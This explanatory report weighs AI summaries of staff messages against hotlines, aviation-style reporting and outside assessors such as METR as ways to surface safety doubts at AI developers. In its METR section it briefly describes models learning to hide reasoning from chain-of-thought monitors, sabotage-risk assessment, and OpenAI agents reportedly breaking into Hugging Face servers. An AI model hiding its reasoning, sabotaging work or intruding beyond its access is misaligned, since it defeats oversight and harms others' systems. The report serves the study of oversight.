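Meta denies the central allegation. A spokesperson told the Guardian, "Workforce management and organizational decisions were and are made by people ...", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Sued for Allegedly Using AI to Lay Off Employees on Leave*. The company says business leaders used neutral, documented criteria to choose whom to lay off, according to the law firm Holland & Hart. On 17 July the judge, William Orrick, refused to halt the layoffs. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over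 Alleged AI-Selected Termination* explains that the employees had not yet shown irreparable harm, although the judge found "serious questions going to the merits" of their claims.

The case matters here because the employees allege that Meta used everyday data to compile a list of people to dismiss. They don't allege that it searched for people who had raised safety concerns. Still, an engineer who reads about the case may conclude that a promise to use messages only for safety is unreliable, whichever side wins in court.

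The nearest case at an AI developer involves leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a February 2026 report by The Information, which cited one person familiar with the matter. When a news article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team reportedly gives the article's text to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The system looks for files or channels containing the published information and shows who had access to them. The Decoder includes no response from OpenAI and says it is unclear whether the method has caught anyone.

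That makes it weak evidence of harm, but the method is plausible. In *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*, former employees told Palazzolo that everyone at the 3,000-person company uses Slack constantly to discuss work. Companies also have legitimate reasons to trace leaks, such as the theft of model designs. But the same search would work if the article described a safety problem, and it would also list colleagues who had access but leaked nothing.

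Illingworth (2026), in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, wrote in September that nobody had yet shown that an employer had read what a worker typed into a company AI tool and disciplined them for it. Such cases are hard to prove, since an employer can give another reason for a dismissal. But the lack of proven cases still counts in the tool's favour, and a company should describe the danger to staff as a possibility, not a known pattern.

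In Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), Benjamin Granger, a psychologist at the survey company Qualtrics, describes listening as disclosed, aggregated and free of punishment, and monitoring as often secret and punitive. Qualtrics sells listening tools, but the distinction is useful. A tool that looks for a single engineer's doubt can be disclosed and non-punitive, but aggregation can't protect that engineer.

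Many employees seem willing to accept a tool with a limited purpose. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *A surprisingly high number of workers say they're okay with their employer*, reports a Qualtrics survey of 1,000 office workers. About 43% would probably or definitely share work messages to help their company find and fix problems with their experience at work, while just under a third were against it. Those in favor did not agree to help the company catch leakers or choose whom to lay off, so a company that used the messages for those purposes could not claim their support.

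### What the law allows

US federal law gives employees little privacy in work messages. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts interception, but its exceptions let employers monitor communications on company devices and systems, according to *Employee Privacy in the Age of AI Monitoring* by Adem, Mitchell and Pontious. Courts consider whether staff had notice and whether the employer's search was reasonable in purpose and scope.

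In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed a public employer to review texts on pagers it had issued, because the search had a work-related purpose and the employer's policies had warned of monitoring. The Court decided the case under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government employers but not private ones. State courts have set some further limits. In the same year, New Jersey's Supreme Court protected an employee's emails to a lawyer on a company laptop, partly because the company's policy was ambiguous. The engineer's remark in a work channel would be much harder to protect than an email asking a lawyer how to report the concern.

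Adem and colleagues argue that these tests fit AI poorly, because software can monitor employees continuously and draw conclusions they don't expect. An employer may tell staff that it can read their messages, but not that a model will compare years of those messages to work out who distrusts management. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to give notice of electronic monitoring, but notice alone doesn't restrict what an employer does with the results.

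The National Labor Relations Act, a federal law, offers a different kind of protection. It protects most private-sector employees below the rank of supervisor, whether or not they have a union, when they act together over pay or working conditions. Employers may not spy on that activity or punish it. Two engineers who complain in chat that exhausted testers are working all night would have a good claim, but an engineer who voices doubt about a product test would have a weaker one, because the engineer is acting alone and the risk falls on customers.

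The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts both why and how an employer processes staff messages. The employer needs a legal basis, must tell staff what it is doing and should use no more data than it needs. Consent is rarely a sound basis, because an employee can't easily refuse. The regulation also forbids using personal data for a new purpose incompatible with the original one, so a company that collected messages to find safety problems would have trouble justifying their use to rank people for layoffs. US federal law has no general rule of this kind.

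The EU's AI Act also bans AI systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a typing rhythm, but not analysis of written text alone. A chief executive could probably still ask an assistant what staff are upset about, as Marc Benioff did, if it used only their messages. Asking the same question of software that analysed voices in recorded meetings could break the law.

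These rules barely address the engineer's main worry, that a manager will read an honest remark and hold it against whoever made it. Laws against retaliation for whistleblowing address that more directly, though a casual remark to a colleague may not count as a report.

### What directors would have to do about it

A summary can also create duties for its readers. Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts require directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. Directors can breach this duty, named after the 1996 *Caremark* case, by failing to set up any system for reporting serious risks, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring its warnings. Shareholders rarely win lawsuits over this duty because they must prove more than carelessness.

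Suppose the board learns from a quarterly AI summary that engineers on three teams doubt the safety results for a model already on sale. The directors can no longer truthfully say they didn't know. If they do nothing and the model causes serious harm, shareholders can cite the summary as evidence that the directors were warned. They need to ask someone to investigate and then consider the answer, but they don't have to believe every warning.

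A cautious company has a reason not to ask for AI summaries of safety concerns. Its lawyers might advise against a tool that produces 200 alerts a week, since each one could later look like a warning the company ignored. A chief executive might prefer to question the software privately rather than receive a regular report, particularly when the software doesn't store the answers. Officers also face legal risk themselves, because a Delaware court ruled in 2023, in a case about harassment at McDonald's, that they owe a duty of oversight, like directors.

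Directors who don't ask about safety also run a legal risk. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people, shareholders alleged that managers had received repeated reports of listeria and that the board had no system for hearing about food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2019. Two years later, a lower court allowed a similar case against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The Boeing case settled for $237.5 million.

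Those rulings penalise having no system for a central safety risk. They don't require a board to search its employees' chats, and a company with ordinary incident reports and a safety committee could probably decline to do so. Companies are therefore most tempted to stay ignorant of the concerns an AI summary would add, which never enter the formal reports. Sending the summaries through the company's lawyers would not solve the problem, because legal privilege can protect a request for advice but not the underlying facts, and the engineer's original message would still exist.

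A board can reduce the risk by having the safety team check the raw alerts first. The team would send directors only the serious concerns that remain unresolved after, say, 30 days, with the name of the executive responsible for each. Directors could read such a list properly and record what they did about it. Because the safety team would decide which concerns the board sees, the board would also need to hear from that team without the chief executive in the room.

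## AI summaries beside whistleblowing channels and outside assessors

The engineer who noticed the mislabelled test had options besides staying silent or mentioning it in a chat thread. Most large companies run a hotline, some laws protect employees who go to a regulator, and Anthropic now has outside evaluators working in its offices. An AI summary is useful only if it surfaces concerns that these routes would have missed, or surfaces them sooner.

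### Who reports wrongdoing, and what happens to them

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to stop it, inside or outside the organisation. Most employees who see misconduct say they report it. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US nonprofit, found in its 2013 survey that 41% of American workers had seen misconduct in the past year and that 63% of those had reported it. In its 2020 survey, the reporting rate was 86%. But these rates cover only people who had already decided that what they saw was misconduct. People probably report doubts less often, such as an engineer's doubt about a test.

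Most reports stay inside the company. In the initiative's 2011 survey, more than half of those who reported went first to their direct supervisor. Few used a hotline, and only 2% went outside the company without telling anyone inside it. The usual first step is therefore to tell a manager, which the engineer did not do.

Estimates of retaliation vary widely. In the initiative's surveys, 21% of people who reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation in 2013, and 79% said so in 2020. Changes in the survey probably explain part of the increase. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, found that in both 1992 and 2010, about a third of federal employees who thought others had identified them as the source of a report also perceived reprisals or threats. The highest figure comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), a study by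 Dyck, Morse and Zingales of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Those were famous cases with a lot of money at stake, so the engineer's risk is surely lower.

Federal employees told the board that, in deciding whether to report, they cared more about whether their agency would act than about reprisal. Neither an AI summary nor a hotline can guarantee that an agency will act.

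Anonymity makes it safer to report but can make the report less persuasive. In an experiment published in 2011, Hunton and Rose found that members of corporate audit committees considered anonymous allegations less credible than named ones and devoted fewer resources to investigating them. NAVEX, a company that runs hotlines for other companies, finds that a little over half of reports are anonymous and that investigators confirm a smaller share of these than of named reports. An investigator can usually send an anonymous reporter a question through the hotline, but many reporters never log in again to answer. If an AI summary omits names and links, its reader can't send a question to the author of the original message.

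Hotlines also receive few reports. NAVEX's median for 2024 was 1.57 per 100 employees, or about 47 a year at a company of 3,000, many of them about how colleagues or managers treat each other. A tool that reads messages could therefore pick up a lot that a hotline doesn't, but the hotline's list is short enough for someone to investigate properly.

The best evidence that internal reports help a company comes from Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), which used NAVEX's records of more than a million reports at US public companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of reports, roughly the difference between a typical company and a fairly heavy user of its hotline, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid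 in settlements over the next three years.

One possible explanation for this result is that managers avoid lawsuits because they learn about problems early from reports. If so, AI summaries could bring a similar benefit by helping managers learn about more problems. Another possible explanation is that staff report more at well-run companies, which would get into less trouble anyway. In that case the reports are a sign of trust, and a company can't get the same benefit by collecting remarks from people who don't trust it. The researchers adjusted for many differences between companies, but they can't rule out the second explanation.

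Stubben and Welch also reported in 2020 that managers were nearly 50% more likely to confirm secondhand reports, from employees who had heard about a problem, than firsthand ones. This favours summaries a little, because a remark that reaches a manager through a digest is also secondhand. But each secondhand report in their data came from a person who thought the problem serious enough to pass on, whereas a digest relies only on a model's judgment of seriousness.

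### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation has shown that people will report small problems in large numbers if reporting is safe. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

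The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

The reporter gives a name and telephone number on a strip at the top of the form. Analysts with long experience in aviation read the report and can call to ask what happened. NASA then removes the identifying details, returns the strip to the reporter and adds the anonymous version to a public database. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the people who can fix it. NASA handles reports of crimes or accidents differently, because the promise of confidentiality doesn't cover them.

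The FAA also gives pilots an incentive to report. It normally does not penalize a pilot for accidentally breaking a rule if the pilot files a report within ten days and has had a clean record for the previous five years.

This is a serious alternative to an AI summary. The reporter consents, gives a clear account and can answer the analyst's questions, and nobody has to read private messages. An AI developer could offer something similar for doubts about tests, with a form that takes two minutes. The engineer might well use it, because doubt was the main obstacle and the developer could state on the form that doubts are welcome.

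Some of the aviation system's success wouldn't transfer to AI companies. Pilots often report their own mistakes because a report protects them, while the engineer would be reporting another team's mistake and would gain nothing. Removing the airline and date hides a pilot's identity because thousands of other pilots use the same runway or approach. At an AI company, only a handful of people might know which version of a model a test used, so an anonymous report could still identify the engineer. A form also depends on someone thinking to fill it in, and the engineer who mentioned the version number midway through another conversation may soon have forgotten about it.

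### Channels at AI developers

In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report that found significant safety worries among workers at leading AI companies. A dispute at OpenAI that year showed how a company could discourage staff from speaking even after they left. In May, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the equity was worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

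Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to equity. The company released most former employees from the promise. In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, mostly from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for a way to raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them came from acts that were not yet illegal.

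Developers have since built internal channels. Anthropic's safety policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. The company has promised staff a way to report possible breaches anonymously to the executive responsible for the policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for reports about that executive. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and runs an anonymous hotline. These channels suit an employee who knows of a broken commitment, but an engineer who thinks the wrong version "might" matter would first have to decide that this amounts to noncompliance.

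California turned some of these promises into law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models to have an internal process for anonymous reports. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but not with anyone accused in the report. The law bans retaliation against employees who report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

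The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only information about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law itself. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage through a single incident. For the engineer, this means that a mislabelled test of a model's ability to help make biological weapons might qualify, but one of its rudeness would not.

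An engineer's remark to a colleague with no power to investigate is not on the list of protected disclosures. If an AI summary relays the remark to the engineer's manager, a court would have to decide whether the engineer had disclosed anything to the manager. An employer could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to its policy that promises to treat any concern surfaced by software as if its author had reported it.

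Other states are following. Starting in January 2027, New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That deadline gives a company a reason to learn quickly what its staff have noticed. New York's general labour law already protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to the public. The Illinois law also takes effect in January 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

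Federal protection is still a proposal, as far as public records show. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would ban retaliation against people who report AI security flaws, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the reported conduct is legal. It would also stop employers from using contracts to make staff give up these rights.

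Some employees go to the public instead. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that a researcher named Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and posted a resignation letter that drew more than 100 million views within days. Three senators who usually disagree about AI backed the same bill. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that lawmakers called for new rules after the researcher warned that AI could escape human control. Going public worked for a general warning from someone prepared to resign, but employees are unlikely to resign over a detail such as a version number.

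### METR's questions and what they turned up

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times, with more access each time. Its staff decide what they need to know and ask the company, without running a hotline or waiting for someone to report a concern.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives a good example of how an outside assessor can use questions. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to sabotage the company's work in ways that led to catastrophe. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions behind that argument and asked it to confirm each one. METR also asked the company to let employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

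One assumption concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to hide that reasoning while behaving as before, which makes monitors that read the chain of thought less reliable. Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The original answer came from a miscommunication inside the company.

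The published account doesn't mention any employee who was worried about the wrong answer. One group may have known how the training worked while another filled in the checklist. An AI summary of the week's messages would have had no concern to report. A search for "training pressure on the chain of thought" might have found the facts if somebody had written them down, but only after METR thought to ask.

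In the same review, METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack, and METR could contact them and other employees privately, but it had managed to interview only one person by the time it published. That person's account showed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it, and Anthropic said it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage. Anthropic could have truthfully given the same answer if staff had concerns but kept quiet.

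METR (2026) was harsher in May about Anthropic's next risk report, from February. It found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of a staff survey about how employees used the company's models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about risk, given its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The usefulness of both staff surveys and AI searches of staff messages depends on the questions asked.

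Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the largest review so far, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They took no payment, though they used Anthropic's models for free. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

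METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

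The difference matters because a factor of two was the company's early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Claude looks for the same kind of softening when it compares draft system cards with staff discussion. Anthropic's leaders had the private version, though, so METR revealed the uncertainty to the public, not to management.

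METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

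In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give METR staff access similar to an employee's. An outside evaluator with such access is called an embedded assessor. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

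There appears to be no public information on whether METR can search employees' messages. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems during the eleven weeks. METR did see the results of informal Slack polls, in which staff used emoji to estimate how much faster AI made them, but it could have received those without being able to search messages. Access "like an employee's" could include open Slack channels, which employees can read, or it could be limited to a badge, a laptop and a few dashboards.

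OpenAI has been more cautious, signing agreements on 16 November with four assessors, including METR, who each work within an agreed scope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

### Comparing the channels

The table compares four ways a concern could leave a team. The last column is hypothetical, because no developer is publicly known to have given an assessor this power.

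| | AI summary for a manager | Hotline | Assessor's interviews | Assessor searches messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Staff may get notice, but don't choose what it passes on | The employee decides to report | The employee agrees to talk | None, unless the assessor asks the author before using a message |
| Anonymity | Weak, since the manager can often guess the author | Good, unless the details give the reporter away | The assessor knows the name and can withhold it | The assessor knows the name, and the company might see the search |
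| Follow-up questions | The manager has to approach the author | Possible if the reporter logs in again | Immediate | Possible once the assessor contacts the author |
| Coverage | What staff write where the manager can read it | What somebody decides to report | A few people, in depth | What staff write in every channel the company opens |
| Independence from management | None | Limited, because the company usually investigates itself | Substantial, but the company controls access | Substantial, but the company controls access |

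The clearest advantage of summaries is coverage. Suppose six people at a company of 3,000 know about the mislabelled test. An assessor who interviewed 15 employees at random would have about a 3% chance of meeting any of the six. A sensible assessor would concentrate on the people who run tests. If that group had 150 people, including all six, the chance would rise to about 47%, but the person interviewed would still have to mention the version number. A search could cover the messages of all 150 in an afternoon, but it could find the doubt only if somebody had written it down.

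Interviews are much better than AI summaries for finding out what a remark meant. "Isn't that last week's?" could refer to a test or a slide, and the engineer who said it could quickly explain which. An employee can also tell an interviewer things that nobody would put in writing, such as a manager's instruction to reuse old test results.

Hotlines do better than AI summaries on consent, and often on seriousness, because the person reporting has thought about the concern and decided to act. A company that replaced its hotline with a summary tool would lose its most carefully considered warnings and gain a larger number of vague ones. It can use both, since a hotline costs little to keep, but staff may then stop reporting concerns and rely on the software to find them.

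### Letting an assessor search instead of a manager

If the manager ordered the reuse of last week's results, a digest sent to that manager reaches the wrong person. A company's own tools can't easily solve this problem, but giving the search to an outside assessor would. An assessor has no release date to protect and doesn't set the engineer's pay. Staff may also tolerate such a reader more easily, since people in the study of monitoring scenarios were more anxious when managers could see the data.

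An assessor could also check a company's claim that nobody had complained. When Anthropic told METR in 2025 that it had received no relevant reports of noncompliance, METR could only record the answer. With a search tool, METR could have checked the relevant internal channels for doubts about the same tests. If it found none, that would be modest evidence that staff had no concerns to report. A dozen doubts would show that the reporting channel wasn't working, even if they all turned out to be mistaken.

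In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which suggests another reason. Korbak had been METR's technical contact while it investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into servers at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR, and that he wrote that talking to METR was his job.

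OpenAI gave a different account, saying that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It gave Forlini no specific reasons and did not link the decision to METR. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote in an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also feared that the company would use the case to limit outside auditors' access.

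An assessor who depends on employees to pass on documents exposes them to disputes about what they were allowed to share, and outsiders can't tell who is right. If the assessor could find the documents without help, employees wouldn't have to pass them on. They would still need to feel free to answer questions about what the assessor found.

Confidentiality is the obvious objection, because workplace messages contain trade secrets, unpatched security flaws, legal advice, partners' plans and news of colleagues' illnesses. Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence even though METR had worked from selected data and interviews. It would be far more worried about a report based on private chat, and it would have some reason to be, since assessors also work with its competitors. METR lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners.

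The company could reduce this risk by keeping the messages on its own servers, running the language model there and showing the assessor only the passages that match a question about safety. It would want to log every search to catch misuse. Management could learn from the log what the assessor suspects and whose messages the assessor has opened, so someone outside management, perhaps a committee of independent directors, should hold it.

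Secrecy also harms the public, because outsiders couldn't check any conclusions drawn from a search of private messages. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. Without helping competitors train models, the assessor could at least publish how many searches it ran, which kinds of channel the company closed to it, how many concerns it found and how many remained unresolved.

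Staff trust is the harder problem. Employees who accept that their employer can read their messages may still object to outside assessors reading them, and nobody seems to have studied which they mind more. A clumsy quotation in a public report could embarrass someone who was only thinking aloud. Whoever runs the search, staff could still switch to phone calls to discuss their doubts. The assessor's independence would help only if staff believed in it, and they have some reason to doubt it. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague with no such conflict review that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could lose it access in future.

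An assessor can't stop a release, so somebody at the company still has to act on what the search finds. A developer covered by SB 53 already has to share anonymous reports with its directors every quarter, and it could include the assessor's unresolved findings. If a release is only days away, the assessor would need a quicker route, such as a named executive who must reply in writing before the model ships.

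The assessor could often protect whoever wrote a remark by turning it into a general question. After finding the engineer's thread, it would privately ask the engineer what the remark meant. It would then ask the company which version of the model the testers had used for each test in the release file. The manager would have to check every test and would find the mismatch, but could not tell which test had prompted the question. METR's checklist worked much like this in 2025, although it did not start from any messages. The method would fail if a doubt were so specific that any question about it would identify the one person who could have raised it. The assessor should then leave the decision to that person unless the danger is grave.
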